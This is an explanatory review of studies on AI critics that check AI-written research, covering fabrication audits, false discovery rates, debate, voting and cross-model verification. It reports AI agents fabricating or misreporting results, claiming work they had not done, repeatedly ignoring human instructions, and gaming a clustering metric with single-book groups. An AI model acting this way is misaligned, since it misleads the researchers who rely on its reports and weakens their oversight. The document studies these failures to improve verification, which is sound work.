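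FabScore reported 144 fabrications in 30 of the papers when its coding agent was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers confirmed 142 of them, a precision of 98.6%. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, reported 337 fabrications in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270 (80.1%). Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers didn't measure recall, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too long. But the results for Codex suggest that Claude Code missed many of them. If both agents divided the papers into claims the same way, the papers contained at least 270 fabrications, and Claude Code found at most 53% of them. The true rate of fabrication could then be well above 21.2%.

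Agents4Science also published AI reviews of its submissions, so Chen and colleagues could check them against the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore had found in 38 of the conference's papers. The reviews raised concerns about 142 of these claims, or 13.8%. They did so for 51.9% of data fabrications, 32.5% of result fabrications and only 10.2% of experiment fabrications, which made up most of the total. Of the 49 reviews that identified a fabrication, 63.3% pointed to a contradiction within the paper and 4.1% to a mismatch between the paper and its code.

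The 13.8% figure isn't the reviewers' recall, because it leaves out anything they noticed that FabScore missed. A single faulty script can also produce dozens of fabricated claims, and the affected papers averaged 27 each, so overlooking one script might count as dozens of misses. Chen and colleagues also compared FabScore with conference reviews, where the task wasn't to check every number. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from critics that mostly compare one part of a manuscript with another.

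It is less clear how much FabScore gained from running code instead of only reading it. In 85.9% of the result fabrications, the number in the paper conflicted with logs or other files that the generator had saved. Only 10.2% conflicted with the result of a new run. A critic that read the logs could therefore have found most of the false numbers without running any code, and with much less compute. Running the code matters more when the logs are missing or when someone needs evidence that a result is right.

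### Matching a number to the right record

A critic with the logs still has to find the relevant entry, and a long project may leave thousands of result files.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon researchers and scientists at US national laboratories, assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114. Nine agents wrote the papers as follow-ups to 15 earlier ones in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Scientists who had worked on the original papers chose each research direction and set the conditions for success. Each agent submitted its code and logs with its paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged every submission four times against questions written for that task, and failing a single question about integrity was enough to fail the submission.

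In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't completed. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. Typical examples were papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

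GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its own 15 submissions on integrity, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 from Claude Opus 5.5 and none from the other six agents. Lee and colleagues found that the judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists didn't check numbers against logs, so this agreement doesn't confirm the figure of 114.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, using the same questions. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Opus passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed. Each model usually gave the same answer when it repeated a judgement, so chance doesn't explain the difference. However, the two setups ran on different software and had different restrictions on opening files, so the models may not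 account for the whole gap. Two critics with access to the code and logs can therefore disagree about how much of the work is sound, and nobody has established which of these two was right more often.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 individual numbers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and most of the rest were settings. The agents' files supported 158 of the results but not the other 53. For 47 of those 53, the same number appeared in the files but described something else. For instance, one paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching number was a standard deviation from a different run. The other six did not appear as results anywhere in the files.

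A critic can't verify a number just by searching for it. In two samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed such a search.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents seldom invent numbers and mostly attach real ones to the wrong experiments. Their own test gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make values that were certain to be wrong, and 88% of these also matched something in the files, so a number that an agent had made up would probably match something too. The conclusion is more convincing in cases like the standard deviation, where the matching entry is closely related to the claim.

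They also tested two ways of automating the check. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 read the passage containing the number, along with the three most relevant entries from the files. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%). In all 19 cases, a value matched the number but meant something else. The model didn't have access to the other files, so it might have done better if it could have searched for itself.

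The second method was an ordinary program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. In one paper, it correctly linked an entropy of 0.8749 to an entry of 0.87487 labelled as that entropy. In another, it found 24 matches for a result of 0.1000, but the best match was a configuration setting, so it didn't certify the number. The program certified only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it also failed to certify about half of the supported ones. A laboratory could let the program certify what it can and pass the rest to a model and then to a person.

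A critic may also check too few numbers. On average, GPT-6 Astra's questions covered about 2.4 points per submission on whether numbers could be traced to the files. It rated Opus 5.5's submissions almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reported its headline results correctly and was less careful with the rest, though they haven't checked enough of its numbers by hand to be sure.

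Critics can also inherit mistakes from a generator's records. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. Fable then wrote a second program to check that everything had run. That program took its list of runs from the first one, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. A critic that reran the checking program would get the same result. It would have to check the original plan to find the missing runs.

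### What running the code cannot settle

Running a program can show what it does, but not whether the experiment was a fair test of the claim or whether the conclusion follows from the result.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of experiments that run properly but don't test what they should. If a model is too large for the available memory, an agent may shrink the input images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64. The program runs without errors, but on an easier or harder problem than the one in the paper. An agent may also replace a difficult component with a table that already contains the answers. Or it may run a method on too small a scale for its advantage to appear, and conclude that the method doesn't work. In that last case, the code could match the paper exactly and every number could be genuine.

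Yu and colleagues built an auditing system, ABE-Ralph, for agents that try to reproduce published machine learning results. Before the agent writes any code, the system lists what a faithful reproduction needs, such as the dataset, the main components of the method and the measure of success. If the agent runs out of memory, it may process fewer images at a time but can't reduce their size. The system then makes three checks:

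- **Numbers.** The method must beat or lose to the baseline as it did in the original paper, and its score must be close to the published one.
- **Logic.** The code and logs must be consistent with the experiment that the original paper describes.
- **Structure.** The program must contain the required components, connected in roughly the same way as in the original method.

A reproduction passes only if it passes all three checks. Across 30 attempts in 12 areas of machine learning, 93% of the runs executed robustly. Yu and colleagues sorted the faults they found into five types. The 93% measures how reliably the experiments ran, not how many faults the checks would catch.

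These checks require a published paper for comparison, which new research doesn't have. Even for a reproduction, the first check is reliable only if the published result is right. An agent that carried out the experiment faithfully and found that the original claim was false would fail the check.

In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers because the agents had made little progress on the research questions. A critic that checked only whether the code worked would have missed this lack of progress.

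A paper's numbers can be reproducible even though the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. According to Maier, agents in the society of agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. But when a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers, 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion.

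This also suggests that text-only critics are more useful for choosing what to test than for judging drafts. Their objections were almost no help in telling whether a draft was flawed, but about half of their major criticisms proved decisive when tested, assuming the same text-only referees made them. An editor with limited computing could start by testing the major criticisms, since they were more than twice as likely as the others to matter.

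Several of the 77 successful criticisms may have concerned the same paper, so fewer than 77 papers may have been overturned. Maier doesn't explain how the editor chose the 276 or whether anyone checked the scripts. A badly designed script can appear to overturn a sound conclusion, just as one of Fa and Culjak's agents found no link with vitamin D because it chose an imprecise analysis. A criticism can also be correct without overturning a paper's main conclusion.

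Some errors of interpretation are visible in the text, so running code adds nothing. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a result that wasn't statistically significant as proof of no effect. A critic that reads only the text could catch this mistake every time. Critics need the logs to catch other errors. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning their plotting program would produce the same graph, but anyone who read the logs would see that the experiment had not worked.

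A fabricated mechanism can be harder to catch than either of these. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing research agents, separates claims that the records contradict from claims they neither support nor contradict. If accuracy in the shortcut project really did rise, FabScore would verify the numbers. It wouldn't check the claim that the network had stopped using the background, because it only checks numerical results and figure labels. GPT-6 Astra might flag that no run had tested the claim, but the existing files wouldn't show whether it was true.

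To find out, a critic would have to run a new test, such as the background swap or Eulig's regime-shift check. Access to the code lets the critic run such a test on the trained network and the photographs, but it may not do so if the generator's explanation seems obvious.

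## Whether criticism leads to better decisions about claims

Suppose a critic swaps the backgrounds of the bird photographs, sees the classifier's answers change, and objects that the network still uses the background. The shortcut paper could still be published with the false mechanism in it. A person or system has to decide what to do about the objection, such as rejecting the paper, removing the claim or sending the generator back to do more work.

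In the earlier example, a critic flags 16 of 20 flawed drafts and 8 of 80 sound ones. If the system drops every flagged draft, 76 remain and 4 of them (5.3%) are flawed. If it ignores half of the flags at random, 88 remain and 12 of them (13.6%) are flawed, although the critic's recall is the same in both cases.

Acting on every objection isn't a general solution either. At the agent-run journal, text-only referees objected to most of the corrected drafts, so acting on every objection would have meant rejecting most of the sound work.

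### Noticing a problem and ignoring it

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers frequently raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it scores high enough for acceptance. Ding and colleagues describe a similar failure on ForeSci, a benchmark where agents make forecasts about research. They use the term "evidence-decision decoupling" for cases where an agent cites the right evidence and then makes the wrong forecast.

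Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, scored noticing and acting separately. They gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 203 tasks based on real life-science datasets. Some tasks contained a problem and others were clean, and the instructions didn't reveal which. For the 102 tasks on checking an analysis, an agent's score was the average of four marks:

- whether its computed results were correct
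- whether it identified the problem
- whether it used a suitable method to deal with the problem
- whether its conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis

In one task, the agent must find the regions of a genome that carry a particular chemical mark. The mark covers long stretches of DNA, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. The program runs without errors and its output looks complete, but it breaks the long regions into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome is marked. An agent that noticed this but still reported the total would earn the second grading point and lose the others.

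Agents got perfect scores in 34.2% of these evaluations, and in 60.8% of those on simpler data checks. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the lost marks to agents that recognised a limitation but did not reflect it in their conclusions. Agents also lost marks for rejecting sound data.

In a third set of tasks, agents proposed hypotheses and defended them through three rounds of criticism from other models. They lost marks for sticking to an interpretation after a valid objection. Only 0.6% of these evaluations earned a perfect score. But the marks also covered novelty, for which 46.8% of the 94 hypotheses got no credit, so the perfect-score rate is a poor measure of how well the agents responded to criticism.

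In the first two sets, the agents checked data and analyses themselves, without a separate critic. They did not always act on the problems they noticed, so poor communication between generator and critic can't be the only cause of these failures.

### Measuring the claims that a system accepts

The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the share of accepted claims that are false:

FDR = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

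If each flawed draft counts as a false claim, the 5.3% and 13.6% above are false discovery rates. A low rate is desirable, but it can be misleading when a critic accepts almost nothing or almost everything.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found both extremes when it asked 12 models to judge machine learning proposals taken from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. Based on the conference reviewers' scores, 458 were unsound and 641 were sound. Under the standard prompt, each model wrote a detailed justification and then gave its verdict. A stricter prompt told it to assume that a proposal was unsound unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong.

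The published rates imply roughly these numbers of approvals:

| Model and prompt | Unsound proposals approved, of 458 | Sound proposals approved, of 641 | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, standard | 449 | 637 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 329 | 623 | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 127 | 426 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 162 | 478 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, strict | 0 | 1 | 0% |
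| GPT-5.4, strict | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 approved nothing, so its FDR is undefined (0/0). Statisticians sometimes set it to zero by convention, which would give a perfect FDR to a critic that rejects everything. GPT-5.4 mini had an FDR of zero without that convention, but it approved only one of the 641 sound proposals.

Llama approved almost every proposal. A critic that approves all of them has an FDR equal to the share that are unsound, which was 41.7% here (458 of 1,099), close to Llama's 41.3%. If only 10% of the proposals had been unsound, the same behaviour would have given Llama an FDR of about 10%, and it would have looked like a much better critic. An FDR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false and how many of the true ones the critic accepted.

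On average across the 12 models, the strict prompt cut approvals of unsound proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but it also cut approvals of sound ones from 91.8% to 36.2%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed (58.9% to 58.2%), so the prompt made the models reject more without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its balanced accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.3%, so a stricter prompt can be worth trying on a particular model.

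The scores came from reviewers who had seen the full papers, and a proposal can look better than the finished work. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

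### Opposite errors in the same pipeline

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, tested whether a multi-agent pipeline could reduce the false discovery rate of AI-generated scientific claims. It evaluated five models on biomedical claim checking, synthetic statistical experiments, and judgments of whether an idea was new.

The pipeline led Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to answer "Uncertain" too often, so they failed to accept many true claims. In many conditions, the false discovery rate (FDR) was undefined. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error by labelling nearly all claims as valid, and had an FDR of 0.75.

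If GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, its FDR should be close to the share of false claims in the test set, so about three quarters of the claims were probably false. This is an inference, because the benchmark's abstract doesn't give that share. If it is right, a claim that GPT-5.4 accepted was hardly more likely to be true than one picked at random from the test set.

The benchmark's designers conclude that these biases depend on the model and that pipeline design alone can't remove them. But in SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 was the model most willing to reject unsound proposals, even under the standard prompt, and it rejected everything under the strict one. So its leniency in the pipeline isn't a fixed trait. The tasks differ too much to show whether the instructions, the claims or the exchange between agents caused the difference. A laboratory that moves a critic into a new pipeline should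 measure again how often the critic wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects claims.

Withholding judgement can be useful if the critic does so mostly on false claims. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are false, and a critic that would otherwise accept all 100 withholds judgement on 50. If it picks those 50 at random, about 20 of the 50 claims it accepts are false, so its FDR stays at about 40%. If those 50 include 35 of the false claims, only 5 of the claims it accepts are false, and its FDR falls to 10%.

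*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that withholding low-confidence answers to scientific questions substantially reduced risk across model families, even where overall accuracy barely improved. However, the confidence scores of CRED's verifiers were too poorly calibrated to show which papers could skip human review. After an "Uncertain" verdict, someone must still decide what to do with the claim. If nobody runs another experiment or asks an expert, the claim stays unaccepted, and in practice a true claim is lost just as if the critic had rejected it.

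### Why more rounds can make acceptance less reliable

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* also found that repeated self-refinement, where a model keeps criticising and revising its own work, raised the FDR of every model tested. This is surprising if each round corrects some errors. The benchmark's abstract doesn't identify the cause, but simple selection could produce the effect.

Suppose half of a generator's claims are false, and a critic approves 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. After one round, the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of approved claims that are false, is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%. Now suppose the generator can reword each rejected claim without changing its meaning and submit it up to five times in all. If each verdict is independent, a false claim has a 67% chance of being approved. Nearly all the true claims are approved too, and the FDR rises to 40%.

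In practice, verdicts on the same claim wouldn't be independent, and some revisions would fix the claim, so the FDR could rise less or even fall. A system should record how many attempts each claim took, because an approval on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than an approval on the first, unless the generator has fixed the fault or produced new evidence in between.

Wu and Raghunathan, who work on training models to check their own reasoning, describe two ways these loops stall. The verifier's scores may rise while accuracy stays the same, or its feedback may be too general to act on. They also observe that a model that can't catch its own error may catch it when shown a reference solution. An automated research system working on a new question has no reference solution, although a new experiment can sometimes serve a similar purpose.

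The rule for ending the loop also affects what a system accepts. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that a fixed number of rounds may not match how quickly the evidence changes. If the model instead decides when it is finished, it relies on the same judgement that produced the error to decide when to stop looking for it. In the example, a rule that counted only revisions supported by a new test would remove the advantage of rewording.

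### The Criticizer at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of critics in daily use. Over twelve weeks, the researchers ran more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books at Amazon. Only the system that needed more computing had critic agents. The researchers ran more than 60 experiments on it, each lasting 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, the processors used to train models.

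In that system, an agent called the Researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a complete training program for each experiment. A separate evaluator, which the agents couldn't change, then scored the result by how often a customer's next purchase was among six recommended books. Engineers had reached a score of 3.79% by hand.

At first, a Reviewer agent described problems in the code and left the Researcher to fix them. The Reviewer's output was malformed on 14 calls in a row, and the Researcher put the same prohibited file operation back into its code six times before any training run finished. The cheaper system, where people kept a file of instructions for the Researcher, had a similar problem. The file said that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, caused overfitting and shouldn't be tested again. The Researcher still tested it at least six times, rationalising that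 the context was different.

The team replaced the Reviewer with a Code Fixer, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and rewrites the program itself before the experiment starts. On its first use, it corrected 14 bugs. One would have run a job meant for eight GPUs on a single GPU for more than ten hours. Most of the others would also have wasted computing time or caused a crash, and only two concerned the evaluation loop or how the program combined its metrics. This is good evidence that a critic can prevent crashes and wasted computing time, but weaker evidence that it can prevent false findings.

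When the critic makes the repair, the generator can't ignore the repair or object to a bad one before the experiment runs. Chandran and colleagues don't report how often the Code Fixer changed code that was already correct.

Unlike the critics discussed so far, the Criticizer, which also uses Claude Opus 4.6, suggests a different direction instead of judging whether a result or its explanation is true. It runs only when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments, and it writes a few sentences. The team had also tried intervening after three experiments, which was too sensitive to noise, and after eight, which wasted too much computing.

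The Criticizer's most useful intervention came after several experiments had combined the same compressed data in different ways. It wrote that the problem was the input, not the model, and told the Researcher to represent which books people bought together. The Researcher did so, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments. Later work built on this change and reached 6.90%.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single free-form critique after a failed experiment often leads to small local changes or an abrupt change of direction that discards useful context. When Amazon's Researcher received the Criticizer's advice, it still had its best program and summaries of recent experiments, which may have helped it change direction without starting over.

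The critics' share of the overall improvement is hard to determine. The best score rose from 4.17% with the Researcher alone to 5.48% with the Code Fixer added and 6.90% with the Criticizer added as well. But each stage also built on the experiments before it, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison. The 6.90% was the best result across 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%. The team doesn't count the Criticizer's unhelpful suggestions or the times it should have intervened but didn't.

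The Criticizer's trigger depends on the score, so it can miss errors that raise the score. If test data leaked into training and raised the score, the system would record progress and the Criticizer wouldn't run. The fixed evaluator prevents agents from changing how the system calculates the score, but it can't show whether a higher score reflects a real improvement.

The cheaper system had no Criticizer, but it shows how this can go wrong. It sorted books into a hierarchy of groups, and its main metric measured how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised the metric by creating more and smaller groups, until many of the deepest ones contained a single book. People noticed that the hierarchy was unusable, limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Over 15 runs, the agent kept optimising without questioning the metric and never met all three resulting targets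 at once. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a fix outside the model.

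## Whether different models, debate or critic training make checks more independent

At Amazon, the generator and its critics all ran on Claude models, so they may have been prone to some of the same errors. A laboratory could try to make its critics more independent by giving them new roles, using models from another developer, having several models debate, repeating the analysis from scratch, or training critics on the generator's failures. Each method targets a different cause of shared error.

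### New roles for the same model

A model that has just written a paper may defend its conclusion. Giving the model a new role, such as sceptic, could remove errors caused by this tendency, but the model would keep the same knowledge and misconceptions.

*Beyond Self-Critique* argues that debaters built on one model aren't independent, because all their arguments come from the same weights. It calls such debate "self-critique with theatrics". Its own system, VerifyAgent, still uses a single model but tries to keep the roles independent. An Advocate looks for published evidence for a claim, a Skeptic looks for evidence against it, and an Arbitrator decides. The Advocate and the Skeptic don't see each other's work. If their claims are too similar (above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same content), the system runs both again and forbids each from repeating the other's claims.

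In a test on 40 research hypotheses, VerifyAgent's answers had an average similarity of 0.852, compared with 0.918 for a debate whose two sides had the same prompt structure. Lower similarity is expected, because VerifyAgent reruns answers that are similar. It marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for the debate, but a single critic marked 20.1%. Recall and the false-alarm rate could not be calculated because nobody had established which claims really were contested. The rate of unsupported claims was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

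Every role in every condition ran on DeepSeek-R1 32B, so these comparisons can't show what a different model would add. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test a panel of different models. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the roles from that of extra computation, since VerifyAgent made about eight model calls per hypothesis and the single critic made one pass. New evidence probably explains little of the difference, because the system's follow-up questions always got the reply that there was no additional context, and 36 of the 40 runs stopped after one round.

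In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave copies of a small Qwen model roles such as mathematician, lawyer and doctor. On school maths problems, the roles lowered a single agent's average accuracy from 87% to 80%, but a majority vote was right about 94% of the time with or without them. On medical questions, the roles raised the vote's accuracy from 79% to 82%. Roles may therefore add useful variety on some tasks, but these results give little reason to expect them to correct a misconception that every copy shares.

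### Critics from another developer

Using a different model family could remove errors that come from a shared parent model or from one developer's training methods. It wouldn't remove a misconception that both developers' models learned from the same public text, or an error that any model would make because the problem is hard.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared different critics on the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of software material in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. A fresh copy of Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the pieces, seeing only the finished versions.

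| Critic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude on a score that combines recall and precision. Every piece contained errors, so the experiment can't measure the false-alarm rate on sound work. The precision figures may be too low, because the scoring counted a real error that a critic found as a false alarm if nobody had planted it.

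Song found the clearest advantage from mixing model families when combining two reviews. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But the critics' abilities weren't matched, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better critic. The GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

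The two models found partly different errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, and only 35 of the 85 distinct errors appeared in both reviews. Two separate Claude sessions shared about 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session. The mixed pair still wasn't statistically independent. If it had been, the two models would have been expected to find about 96 errors between them, rather than 85.

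Some of Claude's apparent weakness may come from the scoring. A program matched the critics' findings to error descriptions written in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, so the program may have missed some correct findings.

A critic from a different model family also has its own gaps in knowledge. A keyword search classed 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini models as claims that a tool or feature within the generator's knowledge didn't exist. If a laboratory uses such a critic to catch fabrications, the critic could therefore reject real methods outside its own knowledge.

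A more basic limitation is that Claude deliberately planted the errors in Song's experiment. The argument about shared training concerns errors that a generator makes when giving its best answer, and the experiment doesn't test those. Jin and colleagues tested such errors and found models more lenient towards their own errors, but only with small open models and short answers about medical images.

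*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares each verifier's average results over all the models in its own family with its average over all the models in other families. The two averages cover different models' work, so a verifier could do better on other families simply because their errors are easier to spot. The study also counts a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, even though they are related.

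Evidence on critics of matched ability is scarce. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports the accuracy of both models in each pair. It scores a generator's answers using a second model's probabilities and tests how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On school maths problems, the results for small models from different families depended heavily on the gap in ability:

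| Second model's lead in accuracy | Pairs | AUC, generator's own uncertainty | AUC, better of two scores from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 29 points | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| 1 to 8 points | 3 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

The second model's scores were more informative than the generator's own uncertainty when the second model was much better at maths, but less informative when the two models were about equally good, even though they came from different families. Six pairs of small models on one benchmark are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a critic's ability may matter more than whether it is a different model from the generator.

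Current frontier models differ as critics. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were both permissive, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A laboratory could use such differences to choose a critic for each task. But two critics can disagree often because one has a higher standard of proof, even if neither can detect a kind of error that the other can't.

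### Debate and voting

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. This could remove an error that only some of them make, if the others' answers lead them to correct it. An error they all make is likely to survive, because none of the answers contradicts it.

Like debate, a majority vote can remove errors that only a minority of models make, and it takes less compute. Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small Qwen or Llama model.

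| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, voting therefore accounted for all of the improvement, and debate then made the results slightly worse. For Qwen, voting's whole advantage over debate came from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate at most 84%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's best debate set-up averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting was ahead even when arithmetic was excluded.

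Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. For example, five agents might each have a bag of ten tokens, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. Each agent draws a token, announces its answer and puts the token back. Each then adds five tokens to its own bag, one matching each announced answer, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, so each bag will have an average of 9 right tokens out of 15, which is still 60%. The share rises to 67% if four answers are right and falls to 53% if only two are. The process is a martingale, meaning that the expected share stays the same however long the debate lasts.

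The result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. If the argument for a right answer is easier to check, agents should move towards it. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as predicted, but the agents were small models from 2024 answering short questions. A stronger model might recognise a good argument more often.

Choi and colleagues also tested an artificial version of the debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for all later rounds. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic questions rose from 50% to 68%. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the answer already. Real evidence is also rarely so decisive, so the result overstates what evidence would add. But it shows that debate is limited by the lack of a signal that favours right answers, and new evidence can provide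 one.

*VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, argues that a verifier can help even when it runs on the same model as the generator. The system runs the task several times and compares the results. If two attempts give different values, the verifier can look up the source or redo the calculation. The generator had the same tools but no reason to use them on that particular value. In the shortcut project, if one copy reported 80% accuracy and another 72%, a verifier could check the log for the correct figure.

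This works for disputed claims. When the same claim appears in every attempt, *VeriHarness* challenges it in a separate session and gives the verifier a set of checks, written by people or learned from earlier failures, that can point to something every attempt left out. For example, if all the copies report that the network stopped using the background of the bird photographs, they will probably still agree after more discussion, but following a standing instruction to swap the backgrounds could prove them wrong.

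The reply is consistent with the findings of Choi and colleagues, whose agents had only the question and one another's answers. It also means the benefit may come from the lookup or the new experiment, since a single critic could have done either without a debate. *VeriHarness* offers its list of advantages as an explanation and doesn't measure them separately there.

Debate can also help when the participants start with different information. *Beyond Self-Critique* cites a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which expert debaters helped a weaker judge that lacked their information. An automated research system could create a similar difference by giving one critic the code and another the raw data.

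In research, models can vote on whether to accept a claim, but they can't easily vote on explanations that each has written in its own words.

### Repeating the analysis independently

An independent agent that repeats an analysis from the data, without seeing the generator's code or account, could avoid the generator's coding mistakes and the errors that come from trusting its account. It may still make the same analytical choices if both agents learned the same habits.

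Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. Each agent worked in isolation, because in trial runs some had found and copied others' results. The agents disagreed widely, mostly because they made different but defensible choices on a few points. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%, and both can be right if the price per share rose.

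The agents' choice of methods depended strongly on the model. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, while all of those on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. So even two models from the same developer can favor different methods. But all 150 agents estimated the changes by fitting a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

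Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise the reports. After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of the results hardly changed. When the agents read the five top-rated reports instead, the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80–99%. Much of this convergence was imitation. For measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read the same examples is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

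In the main part of the study, agents reassessed ten published papers from a management journal. For each paper, an agent rewrote the analysis and reproduced the main estimates almost exactly. Other agents then listed the reasonable alternatives at each step, judged which were valid, and ran 1,755 versions of the analyses in all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process without seeing the Claude agents' conclusions. It also reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers but reached the same overall verdict on only six. The two sets of agents agreed on the validity of 221 (66%) of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao compared. Three of the four differences in verdict came from the choice of statistical test. For one paper, the Claude agents chose a test under which none of the 180 versions supported the published conclusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose one under which 38% of its versions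 did.

The fourth disagreement arose because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed adjusting for the possibility that the groups being compared were already on different trends. The Claude agents did adjust for this, and only 10% of their versions supported the paper, compared with 46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A laboratory could combine the alternatives that different models propose, as Gao and Xiao recommend. Disagreement between the models shows people a choice they might have missed using either model alone, but not which model is right.

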